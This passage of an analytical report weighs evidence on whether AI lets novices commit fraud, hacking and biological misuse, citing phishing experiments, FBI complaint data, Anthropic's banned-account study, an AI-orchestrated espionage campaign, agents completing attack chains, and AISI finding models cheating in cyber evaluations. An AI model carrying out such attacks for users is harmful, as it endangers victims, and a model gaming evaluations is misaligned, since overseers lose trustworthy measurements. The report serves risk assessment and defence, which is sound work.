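| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by an expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the emails tailored by AI, which is the share of all those sent.)

AI helped with tailored emails but made no clear difference to generic ones, since anyone could already copy a template. A beginner who could only copy templates would get about two and a half times as many clicks per email by switching to AI-tailored ones. The expert would get fewer than half as many clicks per email by switching, but could send far more emails. Each AI-tailored email cost about three cents to produce, or roughly 30 cents per click. The expert's own emails took almost half an hour of work per click.

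So the same system could help a beginner succeed more often and an expert send more emails. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, because security researchers built and ran the system. They believe others could build and run one with moderate technical effort, but no beginner tried. The comparison between generic and tailored emails is also imperfect, because the only generic emails were one password notice and one survey invitation, and recipients may have been reacting partly to the subject.

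In a smaller experiment, 54% of participants clicked on fully automated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*). The rate was 56% when a person checked the AI's work and 12% in the control group. The experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, so if the groups were about equal in size, each person accounted for roughly four percentage points of their group's click rate.

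Czybik and colleagues used only models that an attacker could run on their own hardware for the tailored emails, which may explain some of the difference. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes behind the larger study, predicts that stronger models and untrained recipients would produce higher click rates. If AI now matches experts, skill at writing the message no longer gives an offender much advantage. But the offender still has to turn a click into a password or a payment, and then into money they can keep.

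### What victims can report

National crime figures include completed frauds, which the experiments could not study. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints of online crime made to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

| Type of crime | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
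|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

These shares almost certainly underestimate how often scammers use AI. A victim may notice that a celebrity's lips don't match the words in an investment video, but a fluent email or an affectionate text message gives no such clue, and the victim never sees the scammer's translation tool. This could explain why so few complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals use compromised email accounts and false identities to redirect a company's payments, mention AI. It's also possible that these criminals use AI less.

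The FBI similarly infers that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved, because complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. But the gap would also exist if most investment scams used no AI. The interviews are better evidence, because all 34 insiders asked about AI had used it in their daily work.

The FBI says organised groups in Southeast Asia commit most cryptocurrency investment fraud, to which Americans reported losing $7.2 billion in 2025. If half of that went to groups that used AI to write or translate messages, those losses would total $3.6 billion, four times what the FBI links to AI across all crimes. That figure still wouldn't measure the harm AI caused, because many of these victims might have lost the same money to a scammer using a script without AI.

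The label can also overcount scams that used AI. The FBI applies it whenever a complaint refers to AI, so it could include a fake investment in an AI company whose promoters never used a chatbot. The FBI didn't record the label in 2023 or 2024, so nobody can yet use it to measure a trend.

Total losses rose by 26% from 2024 to 2025. Under Murray and colleagues' formula, the increase could come from more offenders, more attempts by each, a higher success rate or larger losses per victim. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints rose by 37% and losses by 59%, so at least part of the increase for this group came from a rise of about 16% in the average loss per complaint. The rise in complaints doesn't show how many offenders there were, because one scam centre can produce thousands of complaints and people may have become more willing to report.

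### Counting first-time offenders

The prediction for scams has held up so far, though mainly among the offenders who are easiest to study. AI took over writing and translation early, senior people kept control of the money, and the clearest documented users are organised groups. None of the evidence here shows many newcomers completing whole frauds alone, which would have counted against the prediction. But interviews about scam compounds would miss such people, OpenAI might not detect them, and victims usually can't tell whether a syndicate or one person took their money. The scam expert who expected people with no previous interest in fraud to try it could still be right.

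To settle the question, researchers would need to know who was behind a large sample of completed frauds, both before and after chatbots became common. For each offender, they would need to know:

- whether the person had committed fraud before or worked for a group that did
- which steps they did themselves, which they bought and which they gave to AI
- whether they received the money and managed to keep it
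- how they would have done the AI's part without it

Researchers could answer much of this from seized phones and computers, especially if police let them compare chat logs with bank or cryptocurrency records. A sharp rise in the number of newcomers who completed a fraud alone would be good evidence that AI had opened up fraud to novices, if most of them had used AI for a step they couldn't otherwise have done or bought. If most of the new independent scammers had once worked in compounds, AI would instead have helped experienced scammers operate without a workforce.

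Arrest records alone would be a poor way to measure how many scammers are beginners. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than one in 2,000 of these scammers, so a person with no record may have avoided arrest until now. Beginners may also be easier to catch, which would make them look more common than they are. If that bias stayed about the same over time, a change in their share could still be informative. A rise would be more convincing evidence of AI's effect if it were largest in frauds that depend on long conversations or foreign languages, and small in frauds where AI helps less.

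AI companies could add to this by reporting how many of the scam accounts they ban appear to belong to people working alone, and how many of those people seem to have received any money. Banks could look for new recipients of stolen money who have no apparent link to known groups, although a syndicate that recruits new account holders would produce the same pattern.

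## Malware and intrusion: from writing code to running operations

Hacking victims, like fraud victims, usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI. The company that runs the AI system can see what the attacker asked for, though often not what happened next. Much of the evidence on real attacks therefore comes from AI companies. The prediction was that skilled people would gain first and that novices would follow as agents improved.

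### What 832 banned accounts asked for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the largest dataset here, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these accounts from a larger set because there was enough detail about what the users were doing. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to a public catalogue of hacking methods kept by the non-profit MITRE, which gave 13,873 observations.

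Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Far fewer used it for the later stage of moving from a compromised computer through the network to a more valuable target.

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising malicious files | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% |

This fits the idea that AI takes over coding first and judgement in unfamiliar systems later. But the 6.5% doesn't show that AI was bad at the later stage, because many attackers never break in and so have no network to move through.

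The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. They added these parts instead of multiplying them so that a zero on one would not cancel out the others. Someone who has built working malware but has no known victim can therefore still score high. The score measures how much a case should worry defenders, and a high score doesn't mean that the attack worked or was likely to.

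The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half-year to 56% in the second. Technical skill is one component of the score. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest.

### Are unskilled attackers getting further?

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, argues that AI can now work inside breached networks for people who lack the skill to do so themselves. The least skilled attackers used about 16 methods on average, and the most skilled used about 20. From one half-year to the next, the use of AI to find accounts inside a breached network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude in live operations.

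Better detection could produce the same rise in risk scores. Suppose 600 low-risk attackers and 300 riskier ones use Claude in each half-year. If Anthropic catches 10% of both groups in the first half-year, a third of the accounts it bans are riskier ones. If it catches 26% of the riskier group in the second half-year and still 10% of the low-risk group, that share rises to 57%, even though the mix of attackers hasn't changed.

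Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. In November 2025, during the second half-year, Anthropic said it had improved its detection of cyber misuse and was developing ways to spot autonomous attacks early. These changes probably helped it find riskier accounts in particular.

The jump in scores also seems large compared with the change in what people did. The typical account used 16 methods in both half-years, and most activity still came early in an attack. If many accounts had scores just below the line between low and medium risk, a small change could have moved many of them across it. Later stages are also linked to high scores partly because the scoring gives more weight to activities inside a breached network.

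The correlation with skill may also be weak because experts can already do most of the work and ask the model for less. They would then score lower than beginners who ask for everything on the part that measures the model's contribution. Skill could therefore matter a great deal to the damage an attacker does and still correlate only weakly with the rest of the score.

The data also have no comparison group, and an account counts as using AI to write malware whether or not the malware worked. The data are good evidence that some low-skilled people now attempt the later stages with AI, but they can't show how many succeed, or how many could already have succeeded with ready-made tools, which were plentiful on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied.

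### Novices in security exercises

Security exercises can provide the missing comparison. Participants usually look for weaknesses in a practice system and prove they have broken in by finding a hidden piece of text. Everyone faces the same target, and it is clear who succeeded.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, compared novices who had AI-written code with novices who had only the internet. Across 101 attempts by 38 people at eight tasks, the group with AI code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second, task-by-task analysis estimated a 59% probability that a random person with AI code would do better than a random person without it. The interval for that estimate, 46% to 72%, includes 50%, so the second result could be due to chance.

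Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who worked both with and without AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of this may be regression to the mean, if participants were ranked by their attempts without AI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps people complete a whole attack, rather than just get one step further. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three chains of tasks, each representing an attack from start to finish.

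Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among participants with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most estimates for completing a whole chain were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed. With fewer than 80 people in each arm, divided further by skill, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

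Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as help with getting started, which may have given people basic skills or just the motivation to continue. If AI mostly helps at the beginning, more people will attempt an attack, but the hardest step will still stop most of them.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a smaller study, also found that getting started was a large part of the problem. It followed one computing student who had about six years of IT work experience but had never tried hacking. Using an AI agent built on older models, the student solved four of five exercises from an Austrian competition. One exercise took seven hours and 19 attempts, while people from the competition who answered a survey averaged 1.8 hours and about four attempts. Part of the delay came from a calculation the student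 had to do by hand because the agent couldn't use one of its tools properly.

The student had found hacking intimidating and hadn't known where to begin, and the agent provided an overview and a sequence of steps. The student was also one of the two researchers, and some of the comparisons are based on only four people. The case shows that someone with related skills can make a lot of progress with an agent, but someone without an IT background might have given up much earlier.

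### The novice as the bottleneck

Getting useful help from AI takes skill, which novices can lack. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave an AI assistant to 41 participants in a live 24-hour competition and recorded 2,299 messages. Many had intended to work alongside the assistant but handed it larger and larger tasks under time pressure. Experts gave it more technical detail and got better results, while less skilled participants often repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer.

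Some participants with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. Crowston and Bolici looked for evidence that skill in instructing AI gives experienced workers an advantage and found none. That skill seems to have mattered in this competition, although participants reported their own security knowledge and AI experience, and the groups were small.

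Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same 17 challenges without human teammates. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost about $96. It wrote its own instructions and chose its own tools, so a user's poor instructions could not lower its score. A novice might therefore have done better by letting the agent work alone than by working with the assistant.

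In a larger competition, AI seemed to help experts more than novices. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event in which 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams each attempted at least one of 36 challenges. The organiser, Hack The Box, found large productivity gains for experienced groups and weaker results for less skilled ones, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). But teams chose whether to enter with AI, so the results could reflect differences between the teams that did and those that didn't. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, which gives it a reason to emphasise the value of skill.

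These exercises don't settle whether experts or novices gain more from an assistant. The two comparisons with a control group suggest that novices do, while the competitions suggest that experts do, perhaps because the competitions included harder problems. The results are more consistent in showing that novices rarely completed a difficult attack with an assistant's help in 2025.

### A state group with a tireless staff

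The best-documented case of AI running much of a real attack involved a well-resourced group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few.

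Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from studying a target to attacking it. In one part of the operation, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. If people went from doing all the work to doing 10% to 20% of it, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, provided they had enough worthwhile targets.

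The review mattered because Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. Testing a login is easy, but judging whether a stolen document is secret and valuable takes knowledge of the subject. A state intelligence service has people who can do that, whereas a novice might have to rely on the agent's assessment.

In this campaign, AI mostly sped up people who could already have carried out the attack, though perhaps only with a much larger team. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially run similar attacks, since the operators relied mainly on existing tools and put their own effort into software that connected them. That software took skill to build, but others can reuse it once someone shares it, much as script kiddies reused older attack programs.

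Some of this reuse had happened by 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found similar methods among spies, criminals and political activists. Some of them used free software that does much of the connecting.

### How unskilled were the others?

In early 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about a month. The attack exploited weak security settings rather than advanced flaws, according to The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*. Amazon's investigators described a "low-to-medium-skilled actor" working at a scale that AI made possible.

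This is good evidence that someone without elite skills can attack many poorly protected targets. It also supports Sanabria's argument that many companies had been safe only because too few people were attacking them. But "low-to-medium" covers a wide range. A breached firewall also only gives access to a network, so the count doesn't show how many victims suffered serious harm.

A case in Anthropic's 2026 report went further. In the spring of that year, one French-speaking activist used Claude to target 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist stole data on party members and donors and built a site where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. Anthropic presents this as AI enabling a low-level activist to work at a standard once associated with states.

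The investigators saw this person work only with AI, so it's hard to tell how capable they were without it. Another operation in the report included two Chinese undergraduates. They studied computing and one had interned at a security company, so they may have lacked experience more than knowledge.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says Anthropic's report shows that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The report does claim that a sophisticated attack no longer indicates a sophisticated attacker. But it also notes that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and that a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. Anthropic selected the cases for being notable or new, so they show what some small groups can do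 but not how often they do it.

NorForge still provides the clearest evidence that true beginners sometimes succeed, because it is more certain that the attackers it observed knew little than that the activist or the firewall attacker did.

### The Binance theft

AI played a much less visible role in the largest theft of 2026. On 29 October, attackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean state-sponsored group, and North Korea denied it.

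Binance's investigation traced the attack to June, when an employee downloaded a tampered copy of a popular AI coding tool. The company replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its cryptocurrency wallet team. In September they offered another engineer a fake job. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that the interviews included a video meeting with the supposed chief executive of a nonexistent company. The engineer downloaded malicious code as part of the hiring process.

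On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. They took the money nine days later. Binance lists the compromised AI tool as one of several methods the attackers used, along with fake recruitment, malicious downloads and a way to make the exchange's own systems authorise transfers. AI mattered in this attack partly because Binance had installed it.

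Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, notes that the methods resemble dozens of earlier North Korean attacks. Binance also reported stopping 57 other attempts that year, which suggests an organisation with enough staff and patience to keep trying against one well-defended company until an attack succeeds. After the theft, the attackers had to move the money faster than exchanges could freeze it. The security firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, but Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion.

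Collier and Clayton observed that almost every victim calls its attackers sophisticated, and a company that has lost $6.3 billion has a reason to do so, so the months of preparation are better evidence of the attackers' skill than the company's description. Investigators who examine a victim's computers can't see whether the attackers used a chatbot to invent the fake company or write its emails, while Anthropic sees the chats but few of the consequences. AI may therefore have played a larger part in the Binance theft than the investigation found, but it doesn't seem to have replaced skilled people.

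### When the agent runs the whole operation

Of the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied, 80% used its coding agent, and their risk scores did not differ noticeably from those of accounts that used other products. The riskiest attackers stood out because they had connected the stages of an attack so that an agent could go from one to the next. The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 methods and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many.

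Estimates of what agents can do alone have changed quickly. TechInformed reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 found AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from simple errors. Later that year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. No earlier model had done so in AISI's tests.

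That simulation had 32 steps. In a chain that long, a modest improvement at each step can turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds, as the chain model of delegation predicts.

RAND's follow-up to its trial shows how much agents can help a novice. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to publicly available Claude models working as agents. The agents solved every one, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the original trial, almost no one completed the harder chains, even with eight hours and chatbots to help. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions to the agents and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

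The follow-up had no novice participants, so it tested what agents can do when someone competent is watching. Beginners may give up when an agent stalls, as they often did in Anthropic's study of lawful coding sessions. But restarting a stalled agent takes far less skill than breaking into a system, so for targets like those in the trial, the hardest task left to a person is now much easier.

Some exercise results may overstate what agents can do from scratch. One agent in the follow-up saved time by building on what another agent had already done to the target. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. But a real attacker has no reason to follow the rules of an exercise, and could also use traces left by an earlier intruder.

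Agents are improving so fast that any conclusion about what novices can do with them may soon be out of date. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year, and that newer models have exceeded the trend. AISI also found that leading models that anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once people run a model on their own computers, its developer can't withdraw it or cut off misusers by banning their accounts.

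The original prediction therefore needs to distinguish between kinds of target. Practice systems have no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests without them are no longer demanding enough. They consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many systems with known, unpatched flaws, or will be able to very soon. Against these systems, novices can probably now do much of what skilled attackers could do in 2025. None of the exercises compared novices and experts using the same agents against a defended network, where expert judgement should matter most.

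A novice who will accept any victim can tolerate a high failure rate, because an agent can attack one company after another with little effort. Someone who wants to rob one particular exchange can't move on to a weaker one, and every failed attempt may alert the target's defenders.

The attacker's goal matters for the same reason. A thief has to turn access into money and keep it, and the Binance attackers needed thousands of wallets to do that. An activist publishing stolen data, or a vandal destroying it, can stop once the agent has finished. Agents are therefore likely to enable leaks and sabotage against poorly protected organisations before they enable large thefts from well-defended ones.

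## Biology: gains on screen and gains at the bench

An agent can carry out most of a cyberattack because nearly all the work happens on computers. Biology also involves laboratory work, so the prediction was that novices would gain much more from AI on written tests than in the lab.

### An argument older than chatbots

People were already arguing about deskilling in biology in the 2000s, when synthetic biologists set out to make living things easier to engineer. Around 2011, Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, described the worry that the new techniques might gradually reduce the know-how the work demands until untrained people could do it, including some who meant harm. He presented this as a possibility and took seriously the objection that much of the know-how would remain hard to acquire.

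Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, then at King's College London, made that objection in 2014. They called the claim that synthetic biology was deskilling biology one of several "myths" in the policy debate. They argued that standard parts and automated equipment do make some steps routine, but mainly for trained people who have a well-equipped laboratory and colleagues to ask. Someone with the right information or DNA is still a long way from a working organism, and further from a weapon.

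Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, from the same year, makes a similar case from the history of large state programmes, including the Soviet and American ones, and of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Money and trained scientists often weren't enough. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this was because much of the necessary knowledge belonged to teams, which could lose it when people left or when secrecy kept departments from talking to each other.

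In terms of Autor and Thompson's model, these critics were saying that technology had taken over some of the expert tasks but not the hardest one. Their evidence is a limited guide to lone attackers with AI, because state programmes aimed for reliable, large-scale production, which is harder than what some attackers would attempt, and had no chatbots to help them work out what had gone wrong.

The first studies of chatbots found that they gave little help, even with written tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two of these studies. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain in accuracy compared with using the internet alone, small enough to be due to chance. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with AI and without it.

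### Novices on written problems

The models then improved quickly. In early 2025, according to a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result was for the model alone, and a novice using it might ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a bad answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Some were multiple-choice questions, and others were coding tasks that could take up to 13 hours. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet and several leading 2025 models.

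The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. However, the interval it gives, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which is somewhat larger here than the ratio between the two accuracy rates. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, which is closer to three and a half times as high. This is still a large gain, and it appeared on seven of the eight problem sets.

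Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without AI 5.1%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the results show that novices with AI can give better answers than experts in a hurry, but not that they know more.

These results come from few people. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Each person therefore served as their own comparison, but ten people can't represent novices in general. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the coding and other long tasks, typically one each.

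The one problem set on which AI made no clear difference may be the most informative. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and participants without AI scored 58.2%, against 53.4% for those with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper made the task one of reading rather than searching for information. If so, much of the gain on the other problem sets may have come from finding the right information, which a patient novice or a librarian can sometimes do too. But this result is less reliable than the others, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

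AI working alone often did better than novices using it, much as in the hacking competition that Tang and colleagues studied. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Most novices tried to check the models' output but judged it poorly. When novices with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

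On a test, a confident mistake costs a mark. In a laboratory, it can cost a week of work before anyone notices.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of novices at the bench took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people whom the research organisation Active Site recruited in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

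Participants spent up to 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus, though nobody made anything dangerous. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and didn't let them ask other people for help. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had access to AI.

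Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, and completing all three was the main measure of success.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully (one core task) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so any estimate of the effect's size is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for.

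Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.3 times (0.69 to 2.35). A modest benefit is most likely, but no benefit is also plausible.

AI seems to have helped less at the bench than on screen. Growing cells would be an unfair comparison with the written problems, because more than half of the novices managed it without AI, so even perfect help could not have raised the success rate more than 1.8-fold. The core sequence is a fairer comparison, because success without AI was about as rare there as on the written problems, at 6.6% and 5% respectively. With AI, accuracy on the written problems more than tripled, whereas the best estimate for the core sequence is a gain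 of about a third. The two studies had different participants and problems, but those differences alone can't easily explain such a wide gap.

AI did seem to help people get further. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because a group that leads at an early step tends to keep its lead at later ones. In a separate model of how far each person got, the estimated probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

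Novice hackers in RAND's trial showed a similar pattern, gaining most on the first questions of each chain. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, or might reach the same hard step sooner and get stuck there. The eight-week trial was too short to distinguish these two outcomes.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Videos can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which written answers mostly can't. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, so the models had only these beginners' descriptions of what they saw. Yet people who used AI more, or sent it more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

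The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways, because Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and treated the tasks separately, so nobody had to carry their own results from one task to the next. It was also harder in some ways, because a real offender could study at home, ask an acquaintance for advice and keep going after eight weeks. The completion rates therefore don't show how likely a novice would be to succeed outside the study.

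### A pilot with ten volunteers

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a smaller bench study, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, an older reasoning model, and the other five had only the internet.

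On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If the same four people would have finished whichever group they were in, chance would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. The paper reports that four people with AI and three without had finished after a second attempt, but its description of the second attempts implies that only two without AI had.

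Experts also stepped in when a volunteer got stuck, which may have hidden a difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the study as a pilot and put more weight on their observations. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The reasoning model in the final study didn't do this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed volunteers down.

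A volunteer can see at once when advice refers to a red button that isn't there. Other bad advice is much harder for a beginner to spot, and such advice mattered a good deal in the Active Site trial.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Many people took the trial as proof that chatbots can't teach laboratory skill. If that were the main reason for the weak result, most participants would have had a sound plan but failed to carry it out.

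RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, checked this against the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on one of the core tasks, in which participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the hands-on work. Anyone who analysed the information correctly could get these choices right, without any manual skill.

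The notebooks contradict the original analysis, which seemed to support the skill explanation. In that analysis, 60 of the 77 people with AI began the task and 56 of those appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 finished it. According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had asked for several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

| People with AI who began the task | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
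|---|---|---|
| Had a plan that could not work | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Finished | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Almost two-thirds of the failures therefore involved a plan that no one could have made work. If all 60 participants had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge when they say the rate could be "as high as" 41%. Participants who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, and some of the others would have failed at the bench even with a workable plan.

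The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, although a wrong choice in someone's notebook doesn't prove that AI suggested it. Hong and colleagues had also found that the models did poorly on this task in particular. The reanalysis reports that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

The prediction held for the models of 2025, though partly for the wrong reason. It was based on the assumption that AI would handle the thinking and novices would struggle with the manual work, but in this task AI often got the thinking wrong. The result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do today, because better models can avoid such errors even if novices' manual skills don't improve.

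Laboratory skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The task was also only one of three in the core sequence. If newer models doubled the success rate in this task and changed nothing else, the number of people completing the sequence might roughly double, from four to eight out of 77. About nine in ten would still not finish within eight weeks.

### How hard is laboratory skill to acquire?

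A week earlier, SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) had already challenged the idea of such a barrier. It argues that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. A beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with a teacher, or weeks without one. Learning to recognise common problems takes weeks to months. Diagnosing an experimental failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience.

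They also distinguish three reasons why knowledge stays tacit. Some of it is muscle memory, some is judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, and some is spread across a team whose members each know a part. AI should help most with judgement that experts could write down, because its training data may include the few cases where someone did. It can't practise a physical skill for the user, and it is less clear whether it can replace a team.

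Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to harm require only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of expert judgement would not stop everyone. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year, and the amateurs who work in community laboratories.

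Most of these people learned from somebody, though. Students have teachers, and competition teams have supervisors and each other, which is close to Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris's point about the importance of colleagues. The figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence that a person can learn it alone and in secret.

The Active Site trial is more useful here because its participants worked alone. Its planners had expected growing cells to be difficult, since people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the group without AI succeeded at it, which supports SecureBio's view of basic skills. But the same group's success rate on the whole core sequence was 6.6%, which supports the critics, who never claimed that each separate skill was out of reach.

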